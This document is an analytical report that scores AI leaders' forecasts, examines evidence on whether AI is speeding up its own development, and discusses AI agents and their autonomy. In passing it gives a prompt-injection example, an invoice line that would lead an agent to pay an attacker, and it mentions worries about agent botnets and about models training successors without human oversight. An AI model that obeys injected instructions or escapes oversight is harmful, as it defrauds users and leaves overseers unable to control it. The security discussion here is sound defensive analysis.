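| Altman (OpenAI) | June 2025 | AI that can work out novel insights; robots that do tasks in the real world | 2026; 2027 | "Likely"; "may" |
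| Altman | October 2025 | Automated research intern; automated AI researcher | September 2026; March 2028 | Goals that OpenAI "may totally fail" to meet |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | Very small discoveries; more significant ones | 2026; 2028 and beyond | "Expect"; "pretty confident" |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | End of the decade; also "five to 10 years" | 50% by the end of the decade |
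| Amodei | January 2026 | AI does most or all of a software engineer's work; AI better than people at everything | July 2026 to January 2027; 2027 or early 2028, perhaps a little later | "Might" for both |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person; smarter than all people together | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest; 2030 or 2031 | "Might"; "probably" |
| Suleyman (Microsoft) | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 | "I think" |
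| Amodei | September 2026 | A swarm of agents able to take over the internet with a botnet | March to September 2027 | A worry, if capabilities keep growing |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | "It's soon" |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" | Before late 2036 | "I think" |

Suleyman's forecast to the Financial Times was about office tasks rather than AGI. A system could do most of those tasks and still fail Hassabis's test for AGI. Suleyman had told The Verge in December 2024 that AGI could be up to ten years away.

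### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis compared their forecasts at Davos, in a session whose transcript the World Economic Forum later published. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. He replied that this would not be "that far off". He expected AI to speed up progress by helping to code and research the next AI, though he allowed that it could not speed up every part of the work, because making chips and training models takes time. He could imagine reaching the predicted level taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

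Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He agreed that AI was advancing quickly in coding and mathematics, partly, he thought, because a computer can check the answers. A chemist, by contrast, may have to make a predicted compound to find out whether it works. He also thought that original science might need one or two missing ingredients. He called it "an unknown" whether AI could close the loop completely, and said that some fields might need AGI first. If so, closing the loop in those fields can't be how AGI is reached.

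The two men's forecasts differ partly because their definitions do. Hassabis counted working robots as part of AGI. Anthropic's "powerful AI" only has to operate robots and laboratory equipment through digital connections, so a system could qualify even if the robots were still clumsy. Hassabis would presumably have given an earlier date for a system that met Anthropic's definition.

Most of the gap between the two forecasts, though, seems to come from different beliefs about AI progress rather than different definitions. Both definitions include original science, because a system can't match Nobel winners in most fields without asking good questions. Hassabis suspected that AI would need a new idea to do original science, while Amodei expected faster AI research to supply whatever was missing. Amodei said the difference "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding".

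Hassabis's later change of mind supports this reading. In October he moved his forecast from 2031–2036 to 2028–2029, and even if he also loosened his definition a little, that probably wouldn't account for a shift of several years. If Amodei has kept to his January dates, the two are now only a year or two apart.

Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline, and Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good for society. When Minton Beddoes pointed out that they could slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He partly abandoned that position in September. Amodei's preference for a longer timeline is some evidence that his forecast isn't wishful thinking, but a short timeline still helps a company that is raising money.

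### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei's forecast about code is one of the easiest to score because it gives a percentage and a short deadline. In March 2025 he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure, so he wasn't predicting that companies would soon do without them. He later complained that people had marked him wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

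As the six months ran out, The Information published an article by Palazzolo and Drew titled *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. That month, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

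That autumn, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic engineers merged into a shared codebase, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted short-lived code, such as scripts that are run once. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it.

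Anthropic published a more precise number in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May, up from low single digits when Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025. The share was probably below 90%, because Anthropic's chief executive had predicted 90% and the company would likely have reported reaching it.

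Amodei's forecast can be read in at least three ways. If he meant all the code in the world, as his words suggest, he was wrong by a wide margin. If he meant merged code at Anthropic, he was late, and the company was still reporting a percentage in the eighties eight months after the deadline. If he meant every line that anyone at Anthropic found useful, he may have been about right. Merged code is the fairest measure because it is what people usually mean by the code a programmer has written, and counting only Anthropic's code already favors him. On that measure he also missed the twelve-month forecast, although he had said only that it "may" happen.

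Amodei was much closer than someone who expected little to change. He foresaw a very fast rise, and AI's share of lines of code went from a few percent to about half in eight months. But that share is a poor guide to how much AI increases productivity. An engineer who writes 1,000 useful lines a week and asks AI for 9,000 lines of disposable charts and tests has reached 90% without getting much more done. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers' productivity would less than double.

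Redwood Research mainly objected that Amodei had called the prediction true and never clearly retracted that claim. This matters more than the prediction being off by a few months, because Anthropic also asks people to trust its warnings. Redwood still trusts the precise claims in Anthropic's system cards and would like the company to publish figures like this one there.

### The research intern

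OpenAI says it met its deadline for the research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company reached this goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

The measurements are encouraging but inconclusive. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This is a reasonable way to get cleaner data, but such outcomes are common in research, so the results may overstate how well the agents perform. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Those tasks would take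 a person about a working day at most, while the definition refers to a few days.

None of this contradicts the claim, because human interns need help too and the definition allows for human direction. But the goal had no required success rate. A system that finishes 20% of three-day tasks and one that finishes 95% could both be said to carry them out, but only the second would be much use to a busy researcher.

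Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI's agents produce over three days of research output for every day its researchers work. But the underlying figure, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, measures how long agents run, and an agent can run all night without producing anything. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

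On the published evidence, OpenAI has probably built something that deserves the name, at least for some kinds of task. But the company itself set the goal, interpreted it and judged the result. For the automated researcher due in March 2028, it could invite outside researchers to choose the tasks and set the required success rate in advance.

### Other forecasts that have come due

Musk's 2024 forecast failed. He made it in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and named no test for whether AI was smarter than any one person. But 21 months later, in January 2026, he predicted the same thing for the end of 2026 or 2027, so he evidently didn't think it had happened. The new date was one to two years later than his first.

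In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small" discoveries in 2026. That was too cautious, since a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a major discovery. Altman's forecast of novel insights came true, but it was easy to meet because AI had already helped find a few new mathematical results when he wrote it. The companies' forecasts have therefore been both too optimistic and too cautious, and AI exceeded the cautious one in mathematics, where a computer can check the work.

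Anthropic's official date isn't due yet. Redwood Research proposed counting the forecast as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the following:

- Run AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would.
- Do virtually all the remote work of a typical company or laboratory in most scientific fields.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

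AI can already prove unsolved theorems, one of the abilities described in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay also lists writing "extremely good novels", but Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AI remains remarkably bad at writing. Anthropic left writing out of the fields it listed for the White House, so a model could meet the official definition without writing good novels.

Amodei's forecast about disease has a much later deadline, but he has begun to state it more firmly. In September he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that he told investors in a November video that several of them "will be relics of the past" in less than a decade. Unless approval becomes much faster than the current seven or eight years, the necessary drugs would have to enter that process by about 2029,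 and they would then still have to reach patients.

### What outside measurements suggest

METR's time horizons are the best-known outside check on these dates. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a 50% horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic was selling when it wrote to the White House. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours.

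METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, it needs many tasks that the model fails. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 can fit the data about equally well. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to find skilled people to spend weeks on each one. Its measurements are therefore least informative now, when several of the forecasts are coming due.

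The results up to that point went against the sceptics. In late 2025 Redwood Research extrapolated METR's trend and expected a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The trend was one of its main reasons for giving powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour horizon about nine months early.

Redwood Research also worked backwards from Anthropic's date to find what would have to happen first. By March 2026, AI would have to usually succeed at tasks inside an AI company that take an engineer a day. It would have to do the same for two-week tasks by June and for tasks lasting many months by September. Real work is harder than METR's test tasks, so Redwood Research halves METR's figures to compare them. Halving METR's 16 hours gives one working day, so in March AI was roughly on the path to Anthropic's forecast.

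By September it had probably fallen behind. OpenAI's researchers still intervened in most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which is far from handing over several months of work. The comparison is rough, because the agents belonged to a different company and an intervention might be a single sentence. The next step on the path is virtually full automation of research engineering in December 2026, which neither company has claimed. Anthropic will probably miss its date, but the date was always more plausible than the 6% estimate implied.

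Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, avoids METR's ceiling by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by about 90% after April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

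That is fast but steady, which is weak evidence against Amodei's claim that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. It doesn't refute the claim, because Astra appeared only at the end of the summer and he may have been thinking partly of models Anthropic had not released. The index also can't show when powerful AI will arrive, since nobody knows what score it would get.

### Why the expert panel expects AGI decades later

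In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

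Much of the gap between the panel's forecast and the companies' dates comes from how the question defined AGI. The institute defined it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires higher skill, but only in "most" disciplines. Suppose AI passes 95 out of 100 such occupations by 2030 but doesn't surpass good therapists and diplomats until 2048. Anthropic could say that powerful AI arrived in 2030, but AI would not meet the institute's definition until 2048. Experts would then have to agree that AI had met the standard in the last occupation, and they might argue about that for years.

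The two sides also report different parts of a forecast. "As soon as late 2026" describes the early end of a range, while a median is the middle, and the range can extend much further after the median than before it. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050 agrees with Anthropic that it could come soon. The panel's headline year also leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance would move the median later, to the year when the 2050 forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8).

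Even if the two sides answered the same question and reported the same part of their ranges, they would probably disagree. Amodei's short timeline depends on AI speeding up AI research, and a forecaster who doubts this has little reason to expect decades of progress in two years. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to found or join an AI company, which then gives them a financial reason to keep saying so. But people at these companies also see unreleased models months before anyone on the panel does.

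The panel's record is a reason to move its dates earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and its survey came before Astra and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. How much earlier is harder to say, because people can underestimate how fast AI will pass tests and still be right that the last few occupations will take a very long time to automate.

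## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

People who expect very capable AI within a year or two mostly expect AI to speed up AI research. It almost certainly does to some extent, since researchers at the leading developers now hand much of their coding to AI. It is less clear whether the effect is strong enough to sustain itself, with each model speeding up research more than the last one did, or whether AI will give researchers a large one-time boost, as earlier improvements in tools did.

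### When the loop sustains itself

A better model helps researchers find better training methods, and those methods make the next model better. But research tends to get harder, because people find the easy improvements first. The loop sustains itself only if each gain in AI raises research output enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a mathematical condition. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If staff and computing power stay fixed, efficiency grows at an increasing rate when

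s + f × g > 1

Each letter stands for the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in something else:

- s is the change in new progress when researchers start from algorithms that are 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI.
- g is the gain in the AI's capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient.
- f is the gain in new progress from AI that is 1% more capable.

The total has to exceed 1 because algorithms that are 1% better need 1% larger improvements to keep improving at the same percentage rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s is well below 1, so better AI would have to make up the difference.

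If s is 0.5, f is 0.3 and g is 1, the total is 0.8, and progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips. If f rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up without either.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. In the example, this number is f × g divided by 1 − s, which is 0.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. At 0.6, ten points of improvement lead to six more, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 25. At 1.2, ten points lead to 12, then 14.4, and the total keeps growing.

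A company can therefore make rapid progress with a number below one, for example by buying many more chips. The number can also rise above one before anyone notices progress accelerating. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow if new ideas became hard enough to find.

### What the companies measure

Each company measures its own progress, and each counts different things. The figures below on Anthropic's code come from its *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026. The figures for its R&D Automation Index come from a talk by Michael Sellitto, one of its policy heads, which Rediff covered in *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from *Research acceleration*, and Google's figure comes from a call Sundar Pichai held with investors.

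| Company | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines merged into its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 figure by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | About 0% at the start of 2026, 3% by March, 26% by August |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days, per day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |
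| OpenAI | The median researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices customers pay | Over $600 in mid-August 2026 |
| Google | New code that AI generated and engineers then accepted | Over 25% in October 2024 |

Even figures from the same company can be hard to compare. Four months before Pichai gave his number, Google's engineers wrote that AI was completing 50% of code characters. Pichai's number was about half that because he was talking about all new code, while the engineers were counting characters in an autocomplete tool. Both figures are too old to show how much code AI writes at Google today.

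Anthropic's index is a more relevant measure than lines of code, because leading research is harder than writing code. But Claude can lead work that people still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Sellitto said that if nobody intervened, models might train the next generation without human oversight as early as next year. The index rose very fast between March and August, but it could level off well short of 100% if the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

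OpenAI's spending figure has risen just as steeply. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the company's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $600 in late August. He guessed that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as Astra. Spending reflects how much researchers rely on agents, but it doesn't measure how much they benefit from them. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although its available computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

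Anthropic's tests under fixed conditions are better evidence of research ability. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. It asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This makes Claude a useful second opinion, but not yet a replacement for an experienced researcher.

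Claude has also run a whole project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude's agents closed 97% of the gap, using about $18,000 worth of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

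### Why faster work may not mean faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the company as a whole has made. In March 2026 the median of 130 research staff thought that AI made them about four times as productive. By October, staff using the best internal model put the figure at around 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

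People may overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. But even accurate answers could overstate how much faster the company is moving, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before (Amdahl's law).

As an illustration, suppose that AI does 60% of the work ten times faster and the rest is unchanged. The whole then runs

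1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 46, and people spend 40 of those on the part that AI didn't speed up. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would run only 2.5 times faster. To do better, AI would have to take over some of the other 40%.

Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Computing power is another likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still takes a week to run, even if a model designs it in a minute.

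The illustration could also be too pessimistic, because AI's share of the work is growing and researchers can change how they work, for instance by trying ten ideas that are quick to test instead of carefully planning one.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled how much Anthropic's researchers were achieving (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagree. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful because many of Anthropic's own staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code until quite recently. Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April it made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. These fixes add a great deal to the line count without necessarily bringing the next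 model closer.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined data on computing, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

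METR based this largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae also reports METR's concern that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.

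Epoch AI's public index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, which seems to contradict METR's finding. The two differ partly because METR saw three internal models that the public has not. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that on public models alone one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate has otherwise not changed. If so, outsiders will not see an acceleration until months after it begins.

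METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training compute faster than before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show that AI alone doubled the pace.

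Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it could show rivals how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That danger is real, but the redactions also prevent anyone outside Anthropic and METR from checking the 80% figure. METR is more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

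### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Its public risk report in August said that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

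In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 and found no sustained doubling due to AI. The card for Haiku 5.5 later estimated a speedup of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models. The estimates differ less than they appear to, and all are uncertain enough that the true speedup could be above or below two.

In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might soon reach the threshold. By 10 November it had revised the prospectus to say the threshold should be treated as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The company based this partly on what it expected from future models, and there is no evidence that it has built a system that can improve itself without people.

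In the 2 November version, the company also admits that it previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it happened, as quoted in *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026). This admission describes a past event, so it carries more weight than a prospectus's usual warnings about what might happen.

### Evidence against a self-sustaining loop

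Even if Anthropic is now moving twice as fast, the feedback loop may still be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%. If the index rises 15 points in a year, productivity grows 3.6-fold at 9% a point, compared with about eightfold at 15%.

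The 9% is a rough estimate based on how much faster engineers are reported to work, so it has the same problems as the surveys. If engineers overestimate their gains, the loop is even weaker. However, the gain per point has been increasing lately. In July, two of the paper's authors wrote for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Another reason for doubt is that AI may be using up the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes very quickly at first, but people still have to climb for the rest. Some improvements also have a limit that no AI can exceed. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

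METR tested six AI models as agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The models started from a heavily optimised version, and each could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Claude's much larger 52-fold speedup started from code with far more room for improvement. Frontier developers have optimised their methods for years, so the speedrun is probably a better guide to how agents would do on their hardest problems, though newer models may do better.

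AI could also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and think it could happen because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although OpenAI reported generally rising success rates. If Naam is right, the rapid gains on other tests are little help in predicting how soon AI can do research that is hard to check.

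### Whose forecasts depend on the loop

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned in a joint paper that AI progress could become uncontrollable in the coming years. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and senior people at rival companies, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported their finding that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete shows when it might do the research, but not whether the resulting improvements would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.

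Amodei's forecast depends most on the loop, because he expects faster research to supply whatever today's AI lacks. At OpenAI, Pachocki's fear of much larger jumps also depends on it. So does the forecast of Alexandr Wang at Meta, who expects AI to automate AI research and then transform other fields. Google DeepMind's safety researchers plan for a runaway loop, but Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs could come without one. At Microsoft, Suleyman's forecast for office work requires only continued ordinary progress.

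To settle whether AI is speeding up its own development, developers would have to measure how much each gain in AI capability adds to research progress when staff and computing power stay the same, and repeat this for several generations of models. Outsiders lack most of the data. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending partly on model size and on how much of the training process they cover. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI for research. They want companies to publish that figure, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

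A company could also give a new model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with the previous one for a few months, and ask outside judges to compare the results without knowing which model each team had. This experiment could slow down a company in a race, and it would miss bottlenecks that all the teams share, such as a shortage of chips. But it would measure research results, whereas most of today's figures measure lines of code, spending or employees' impressions.

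## From assistants to agents

All nine companies now build agents for customers, or models designed to power such agents. OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex, Anthropic has Claude Code and Google has Jules. Microsoft sells businesses tools to build their own agents. DeepSeek described a model it released in August 2025 as its first step towards the agent era.

The companies also agree about much of what can go wrong. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, opened a consultation with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which drew more than 80 substantive replies. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that respondents generally treated agents as different in kind from both chatbots and ordinary software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and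 colleagues, 2026) found that respondents also widely agreed that security worries are holding back adoption.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes prompt injection as "a currently unsolved weakness" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as a line in an invoice claiming that the supplier has changed its bank account. If an agent acts on that line, it sends money to the attacker, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

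### How the companies grade autonomy

OpenAI's scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, has five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Suppose a supplier sends a company an invoice for office chairs. A chatbot can explain the payment terms, and a reasoner can work out whether the total matches the order, but a person still decides whether to pay. An agent pays the bill once someone gives it the job and access to the bank account. An innovator might invent a better way to handle all the company's bills, and managers would decide whether to adopt it. An AI organisation would do all the company's work, including choosing the chairs, and people would decide little beyond the company's purpose.

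These stages rank what AI can do, not what it should be allowed to do. A system that could run a company might still have to wait for a signature before each payment. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, grades autonomy separately from capability. It argues that more capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but not necessarily the right choice. The autonomy scale has five levels above "no AI", and the table applies each to the same invoice.

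| Level | What the AI does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reads the invoice and fills in the payment form | Whether the bill is correct, and whether and when to pay it |
| Consultant | When asked, compares the bill with the order and recommends paying | Whether to take the advice |
| Collaborator | Shares the month's bills with a clerk and discusses difficult ones | How to divide the work, and which payments to make |
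| Expert | Runs the process and asks the clerk about odd cases | The odd cases, and general guidance |
| Agent | Pays the bill, records it and deals with any complaint | Nothing about this bill, because someone has already handed over the job |

DeepMind's researchers reserved the word "agent" for full autonomy. Most products that companies now sell as agents would count only as collaborators or experts on the researchers' scale.

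In December 2024, Anthropic drew a simpler distinction between workflows, whose steps programmers fix in advance, and agents, in which the model chooses the steps. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praised Anthropic for defining "agent" at all, since most people who use the term assume that everyone shares their definition.

A workflow for the invoice might compare the total with the order, pay if they match and the sum is below $10,000, and send everything else to a clerk. When it pays automatically, the manager who set the limit has already made the decision, and nobody reviews the invoice. An agent might also search the company's email, find that two chairs arrived broken, and ask the supplier for a discount. A person chose the agent's goal and what it can access, but did not choose these steps.

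A workflow that runs with no human approval can therefore be more predictable than an agent that needs approval for every payment. Anthropic said the most successful teams it had worked with used simple designs, and a workflow is probably the better choice for routine invoices.

### Did agents join the workforce?

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That month Zuckerberg said that Meta and its competitors would probably have AI in 2025 that could work as a mid-level engineer. In April Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, said he expected AI employees, with their own accounts and passwords, to appear on company networks within a year.

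Programming came closest to these forecasts. By that autumn AI was writing about half of the merged code at Anthropic, though engineers still directed and checked the work. Agents did much worse elsewhere. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. Models have improved a great deal since, but this result is a fair test of forecasts about 2025.

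Usage was also concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of agent activity on Anthropic's API when the company studied it in early 2026, far more than any other field. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and some arguably did, but his claim about company output is hard to defend outside software.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. The remark may partly reflect Meta's own models, but he was spending heavily on AI and had good commercial reasons to say the opposite.

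Time horizons had been growing very quickly, but this doesn't necessarily contradict him, because METR's headline horizons are for a 50% success rate. Whether anyone can hand over a job at that rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily people can spot it. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to write some software and one hour to check an agent's version. If the agent succeeds half the time, she spends one hour checking and, on average, five redoing failed work. She saves four hours on average, so a 50% success rate is good enough in this case.

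The invoice is different. A clerk might handle it in ten minutes, at a cost of $5, and checking the agent's work properly would take her nearly as long. The company saves money only if nobody checks. If a wrong payment then costs $5,000 on average, the agent has to be right 99.9% of the time just to break even:

1 − 5/5,000 = 0.999

If b = 1 in the time-horizon formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate has a horizon of about ten minutes at 99% and one minute at 99.9%. These numbers are only illustrative, because METR's tasks can't measure such rare failures. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%.

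An agent can be too unreliable to pay invoices and still be dangerous at breaking into computers, because an attacker can usually keep trying until one attempt works. An agent that pays 99% of invoices correctly will get about five in 500 wrong. If each independent break-in attempt has a 1% chance of working, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success.

### The incidents of 2026

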